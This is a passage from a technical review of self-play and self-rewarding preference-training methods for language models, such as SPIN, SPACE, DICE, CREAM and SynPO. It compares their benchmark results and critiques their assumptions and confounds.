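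Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the policy equals the dataset's distribution. A classifier does best when its predicted probabilities match the true ones, and here that happens only if $\pi_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$. They also prove that training leaves a policy unchanged if it already matches the dataset's distribution. They present these results as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN has the same fixed point, and with $\beta=1$ an exact iteration of SPIN would also reach the dataset's distribution in a single step. In practice, the methods differ when they train on a limited number of responses, because SPIN can then widen every gap by moving probability to text that appears in no pair.

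The experiments again used 50,000 UltraChat examples. Besides SPIN, the researchers adapted two other contrastive losses to self-play by making the dataset response the winner of every pair. Identity preference optimization (IPO) pushes the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed value instead of widening it indefinitely. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. The table gives Mistral-7B's average over ten tests, which partly overlap with those for T-SPIN. The model averaged 48.42 before training.

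| Method | 1st iteration | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Self-play IPO | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Self-play SimPO | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SPACE did better after one iteration than any of the others did after five, and it kept improving. SPIN declined after the third iteration. SimPO declined after the second, and its apparent recovery at the end is probably due to a misprint. Its score on one test, MMLU-Pro, jumps from 30.01 to 39.40 while most of its other scores hardly change. Without that jump, its final average would be about 48.4. IPO barely changed on Mistral-7B, but on Zephyr-7B its GSM8K score fell from 32.26% in the second iteration to 15.83% in the fifth.

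On Zephyr-7B, SPACE's advantage was smaller. SPACE raised the model's score from 44.88 to 49.00, while SPIN's score peaked at 48.25 and ended at 47.26. A developer who tested each iteration and kept SPIN's best model would have been only 0.75 points behind SPACE.

These results and those for T-SPIN are not fully independent evidence that SPIN declines. SPIN's third-iteration scores on Zephyr-7B are identical in the two papers on all eight tests they share, so they appear to come from the same trained model. The fifth-iteration scores differ, and by a lot on IFEval, with 22.88% in one paper and 11.75% in the other. When runs of the same method vary that much, a fall of half a point in an average means little. SPACE's lead of 3.1 points over SPIN's best result on Mistral-7B is much harder to attribute to chance. SPACE and T-SPIN also came out ahead of SPIN in the comparison of self-play methods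 in *IRIS*, described earlier.

During SPACE's first iteration, the rewards of dataset responses rose, as intended. In the next two iterations, they stayed near zero while the rewards of the model's own samples kept falling. The model therefore seems to learn in later iterations mostly by moving away from its own outputs.

Some of SPACE's stability may come from the scale of its rewards. SPACE has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, ten times the value that Chen and colleagues used for most iterations. Once a dataset response's log-probability has risen by 5, its influence on training drops to less than 1% of the maximum. In SPIN with $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability gap between the two responses would have to grow by 50 to produce the same drop. Running SPIN with $\beta=1$ would show how much of the improvement comes from scoring responses separately.

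The researchers also varied how many samples the model generated per prompt. The hours are for one iteration on eight H100 GPUs, including generation and training.

| Own samples per prompt | 1st iteration | 2nd | 3rd | Hours per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

Extra samples per prompt helped at first, but the advantage had disappeared by the third iteration. Two iterations with one sample per prompt, the second using fresh samples from the improved model, took about eight hours and scored higher than one iteration with three samples per prompt, which took eleven. Training for more epochs on the first iteration's samples was also less effective than running a second iteration, as Chen and colleagues had found with SPIN.

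SPACE changes how the loss uses the labels more than α-SPIN or T-SPIN does, because it no longer compares the two responses in a pair. It keeps SPIN's labels, so training always pushes the probability of dataset responses up and that of the model's own samples down, even when the model's sample is better. In the earlier example with responses of quality 9 and 6, SPACE would lower the model's average quality just as SPIN does, because a loss that reaches its target more reliably still does so when the target is worse than the model.

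### Training only on the differences

Even a poor summary usually shares many words with a good one, so ranking one whole summary above another penalises some wording that was right. *DRIFT*, a method that Liao, Song and Lu presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, removes the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both responses and applies SPIN's loss to the rest. A second loss trains the model to give each word of the dataset response a high probability somewhere in its output. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 82,000 summarisation examples in Chinese and English and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in words with the dataset's summary. The score was 44.00 after SFT. Over four iterations, DRIFT reached 47.29, 48.35, 48.60 and 48.74, while SPIN reached 46.03, 46.14, 46.11 and 44.86. In the first iteration, leaving out the masking lowered DRIFT's score by 0.80 points,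 and leaving out the word-level loss lowered it by 0.30. Training directly on matching words tends to raise ROUGE-1, so the summaries may have improved less than the scores did. Masking also can't restore a vanishing gap, since it removes all of the text when two responses are identical. It limits the preset ranking to the passages where the responses differ, but still ranks the dataset's wording higher there, even when the model's wording is an equally good paraphrase.

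## Methods in which the model's own response can win, still without an outside annotator

α-SPIN, T-SPIN and SPACE all keep the dataset response as the winner over the model's latest sample. If it need not win, something has to decide which response does, and Direct Nash Optimization paid GPT-4 to do so. Researchers have tried four cheaper ways. The model can judge its own responses, a trained copy of it can rewrite them, users' complaints can identify the losers, or a program can check the answers.

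### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B both write and score the responses. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a response, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 responses wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had.

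Each iteration then has four steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every response three times, awarding up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the three scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless they tie, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO.

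The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38% after one further iteration and 20.44% after two. Responses more than doubled in length over those iterations, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for longer answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

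Yuan and colleagues hoped that the model's judging would improve along with its writing, and it did, slightly. Its agreement with human rankings was 78.7% after the initial fine-tuning and 81.7% two iterations later. The judging examples made a much bigger difference, since a model trained without them agreed with human rankings on only 65.1% of pairs. The method therefore still depends on human responses and human rankings. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training.

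Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran both self-rewarding and SPIN from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Over four iterations, self-rewarding raised the raw win rate from 5.96% to 19.69%, while SPIN's best was 6.83%. As in the Direct Nash Optimization studies, the model had not been fine-tuned on the responses that SPIN used as winners, a step that probably helped the original SPIN.

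### Ranking by log ratios

A model that has been through DPO can also rank responses without a judging prompt, because its implicit reward is already a score. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this score to build new preference pairs, in a method called DICE. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each response receives the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

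where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ sets a penalty on length. The responses with the highest and lowest rewards form the pair for the next round of DPO.

Suppose a model has written three answers to the question about commuters in Southampton, with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.02$:

| Answer | Length | Log-probability before last round | Log-probability now | Log ratio | Length penalty | Reward |
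|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, then buses | 400 | −130 | −118 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Invented percentages | 300 | −80 | −84 | −4 | 6 | −10 |
| Disclaimer, then several padded paragraphs | 1,200 | −310 | −290 | 20 | 24 | −4 |

The short answer with the disclaimer becomes the chosen response. Without the length penalty, the padded answer would be chosen instead. The answer with invented percentages becomes the rejected response because the last round of training made it less probable, although it is still the most probable of the three.

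Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers set $\alpha$ so that the average difference was close to zero. Both removing the penalty and doubling it lowered the length-controlled win rate.

DICE was tested on two models that had already been trained with DPO on GPT-4's judgements. Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a version of Llama 3 8B. Continued DPO on the old pairs peaked at 13.40% and 22.50%. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own samples, the log ratio matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data.

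DICE collects no new judgements, but it still relies on old ones. The model gained its scoring ability from a first round of DPO on those judgements, and DICE also mixes about 10,000 of the original preference pairs into the later training. The log ratio gives higher scores to whatever the last round encouraged, including its mistakes, and nothing in the new samples can correct those mistakes. In a third round, the win rates dropped to 14.02% and 20.61%. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop.

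### How a judge's errors grow

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to pairs of responses of similar quality. The model has to label one response as better even when a careful reader would have no preference, and DPO treats that arbitrary label as certain. The updated model then labels the next batch, so the earlier arbitrary labels influence later ones.

Their remedy compares the current model's ranking of five responses with the previous model's ranking. Five responses make ten pairs. If the two models order eight pairs the same way and two differently, Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between rankings, is $(8-2)/10=0.6$. CREAM converts this to a consistency rate, $C=(\tau+1)/2=0.8$, and trains with

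$$C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term swaps the winner and loser. With $C=0.8$, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model's predicted preference for the winner is 80%, so minimising the loss does not widen the margin indefinitely.

The researchers tested CREAM on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on 3,400 human-annotated examples. The models ranked responses by log ratios. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. For the fixed-weight version, the researchers chose $C$ by trial instead of measuring agreement.

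| Model and method | After SFT | 1st iteration | 2nd iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, fixed weight | 49.35 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 3, self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3, fixed weight | 80.24 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |

On Llama 2, the fixed weight alone prevented nearly all the damage, so treating every label as less certain seems to matter more there than measuring agreement between successive models. CREAM also averages the consistency rate over all prompts, so within an iteration it gives close pairs the same weight as clear ones, even though the close pairs motivated the method.

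Successive models can also agree and still be wrong, since one is a slightly modified copy of the other and may share its biases. Even with CREAM, the models ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly. When the researchers replaced self-judging with an external reward model and the tests' answer labels, Llama 2 scored 59.35, almost nine points more than with CREAM. On Llama 3, CREAM scored 1.25 points higher than this version.

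Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the direct harm of wrong labels from the harm they do by corrupting the judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and used GPT-5 to measure the quality of its answers. The model's own verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three iterations of self-rewarding raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%.

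They then flipped some of the correct verdicts, which lowered the initial agreement to 72.1%. After a first update shared by both runs, the model continued to judge itself in one run, and a frozen copy took over the judging in the other. Quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with self-judging but only 0.1 with the frozen judge, so most of the harm from the wrong labels came through the updated judge.

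This can happen without deliberate corruption. In an ordinary run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three iterations, while three larger models remained stable or improved. At the start, the small model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues warn that the level of agreement needed varies with the model and the task.

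Freezing the judge prevents this feedback but also rules out the improvement in judging that Yuan and colleagues found. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues estimated which changes to the model's parameters would alter its verdicts on 16 sample responses, and halved the part of each update that made such changes. With this restriction, the small model finished at 84.4%, still below its starting score. For the three larger models, the restriction lowered scores by no more than 0.3 points.

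### When chosen and rejected responses grow alike

Self-judging can also run out of useful pairs, even with an accurate judge. In SPIN, the gap between chosen and rejected responses vanishes as the model's samples approach the dataset responses. In self-rewarding, the model writes both responses, so training improves the worse one along with the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and found that the score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over four iterations. They also prove a bound on the DPO gradient that goes to zero as the model's representations of the two responses converge. Intuitively, raising the probability of one response while lowering that of a near-copy produces updates that cancel.

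The researchers overstate their results when they call this a collapse of training. The raw win rate of ordinary self-rewarding rose in every iteration, although the gains got smaller after the first two.

Temporal self-rewarding uses responses from an earlier and a later model. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them. The current model's best response becomes the chosen response, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. The best of these replaces the chosen response if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

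Each iteration requires two rounds of training, so the researchers compared two iterations of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B had a raw win rate of 29.44% with this method and 19.69% with self-rewarding, and its length-controlled win rates were 27.94% and 19.92%. A version that used the initial model's responses but no future model reached 29.06% raw and 25.73% length-controlled in four iterations. Older rejected responses therefore account for most of the gain, as they did in α-SPIN. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, whose raw win rate was 33.66% with the temporal method and 32.91% without it.

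Keeping the responses apart doesn't make the judge more accurate. When a separate 13-billion-parameter judge model replaced self-judging, both the ordinary and the temporal method improved significantly. The researchers also acknowledge that the temporal method would not work if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement. The method still relies on some outside judgement, because GPT-4o checked the 1,871 examples that taught the model to score responses.

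### A trained improver

Improving an existing answer may be easier for a model than writing a good one from scratch. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, SynPO, on this idea. SynPO starts with 18,000 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's responses to them, and uses these responses to train an improver instead of making them the winners.

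In each iteration, the current model answers the 18,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the initial model, the improver, to produce GPT-4 Turbo's response from a prompt and the current model's answer. Another copy, trained to write prompts from three keywords, supplies 50,000 new prompts per iteration. The current model answers these prompts, and the improver rewrites the answers. The rewrite is the chosen response, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt is the rejected one. The researchers then train the initial model again on all the synthetic pairs collected so far, using the SimPO loss.

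Over four iterations, the length-controlled win rate rose from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers also ran self-rewarding with the same 18,000 responses plus 16,000 judging examples from GPT-4 Turbo, and it reached 26.1% for Mistral and 24.8% for Llama.

SynPO's results also include a useful test of the preset ranking. Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 directly on the 18,000 dataset responses in several ways:

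| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.4% |
| Preset ranking, dataset response against own sample | 11.6% |
| SFT on the dataset responses | 20.1% |
| SFT, then the preset ranking with new samples | 24.6% |
| SynPO, four iterations | 32.1% |

The preset ranking worked badly on its own and much better after SFT, which supports the suspicion that the studies of Direct Nash Optimization underestimated SPIN by omitting SFT. SFT followed by one round of the preset ranking accounts for 19.2 of SynPO's 26.7 points. The remaining 7.5 points came from a procedure with far more prompts and four iterations, so they can't all be attributed to the improver.

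SynPO assumes that the rewrite is the better response, instead of assuming that the dataset response is. To guard against bad rewrites, the researchers kept only pairs in which a scoring model rated the rewrite well above the rejected response. They used a small reward model, PairRM, for Mistral and a larger one, ArmoRM, for Llama 3. They describe ArmoRM as Llama 3 itself, but it is a separate reward model, trained on about a million preferences according to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. SynPO therefore still relies on an outside annotator to select pairs, and the annotator's quality seems to matter. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3 but fell by 3.6 for Mistral, and the researchers attribute the difference to PairRM being worse at filtering out wrong answers.

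### Rewrites closer to what the model would write

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *SGPO*, object to SPIN's dataset responses, whatever their quality, because they never change and may be far from anything the current model would write. Suppose that a dataset response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −200 under the model, which gives a typical probability per token of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. A rewrite of the model's own answer, of the same length, might have a log-probability of −90, or about 41% per token. Even if both are equally good, the model has to change much less to write the second, and it has fewer differences of style to learn.

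Lee and colleagues also criticise SynPO for keeping the improver separate from the policy, because the improver then can't adapt as the policy changes. SGPO uses one model for both, and the prompt determines whether it answers or improves an answer. To train the model to improve answers, the researchers have GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the initial model's answers to a small set of prompts, using the dataset responses as a guide. They filter out rewrites to which the model assigns unusually low probability. They also leave the dataset response out of the model's input during this training so that the model doesn't learn to copy it.

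To make each preference pair, the model answers a prompt and then improves its answer using the dataset response as a reference. The improved answer is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. The dataset response therefore still guides training, but the model no longer has to reproduce it.

Lee and colleagues report length-controlled win rates up to 16.02% higher than DPO's for Qwen2.5-7B and up to 6.28% higher for Llama 3 8B. SGPO needs no preference labels, but it needs dataset responses and GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites. Like SynPO, it assumes that the improver's version is better, so an improver that adds confident but false details would teach the policy to do the same.

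### Responses that users disliked

A company with a deployed chatbot has plenty of examples of bad responses, because users complain, correct the model or repeat their requests. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples by reversing the preset ranking, so that a fresh sample from the current model always wins and a response that a user disliked always loses. (It is unrelated to Liao, Song and Lu's summarisation method of the same name.)

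The data came from about 89,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A classifier based on GPT-4 found dissatisfied users in 12% of them and satisfied users in 5%. The current model generates the winning response from the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. Before the first iteration, the researchers also trained the model on 491 pairs in which ChatGPT had turned a response the user disliked into one the user liked.

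The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WildBench is a set of difficult requests from real users, and the last two columns are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPIN used the responses that users liked as its winners. Both methods ran for two iterations after the training on 491 pairs.

| Training | WildBench score | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 37.69% | 39.73% |
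| 491 pairs only | 49.11 | 42.67% | 42.06% |
| SPIN, about 4,000 responses | 37.86 | 20.56% | 29.00% |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 responses | 51.06 | 43.79% | 41.49% |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 responses | 51.69 | 46.64% | 42.72% |

The 491 pairs account for more than half of DRIFT's 8.95-point gain in raw win rate and most of its length-adjusted gain. The rest of the training helped more on WildBench.

SPIN made the model much worse. The researchers suggest that its fixed set of winning responses became stale, but the scores had already dropped sharply after the first iteration. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's responses, even those that had satisfied users, were worse than what Qwen2.5 could already write, so SPIN's preset ranking would have favoured the worse response from the start.

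DRIFT's reversed ranking avoids a fixed ceiling but has no target. Suppose the winners are ordinary samples from the model and the reference model resets at every iteration. The calculation that gave a factor of $1-1/\beta$ for SPIN's gap now gives $1+1/\beta$ for the gap in log-odds between the model and the disliked responses. With $\beta=1$, this gap doubles at every exact iteration. If the model uses bullet points slightly more often than the disliked responses do, training will keep making them more common, whether or not users want them. In practice, early stopping limits this drift. The 14-billion-parameter model's raw win rate peaked at 48.63% in the first iteration on the full data and fell to 45.33% in the second.

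### Rules that check the answer

For some tasks, a program can decide which response wins, as in a training recipe in the verl library named after SPIN. The model writes several solutions to each GSM8K problem, a rule ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. As in SPIN, the reference model can be updated from the policy at regular intervals. Unlike SPIN, the recipe does not fix the winner in advance, so a correct solution by the model can win, and the pair does not have to include a solution from the dataset. The recipe's documentation presents this as a way to follow Chen and colleagues' suggestion to use a changing target.

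The example set-up uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the documentation reports no measured gain. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who got a large gain on GSM8K by pairing correct and incorrect solutions. They also used human-written solutions and an SFT term, so their result does not directly test the recipe.

The outside information in this case is the answer key, which stays fixed as the model changes. It can't be used to rank two solutions that reach the same answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as much as a sound solution. If all the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, the rule can't produce a useful pair. The rule also can't be applied to most open-ended requests, because they have no answer key.
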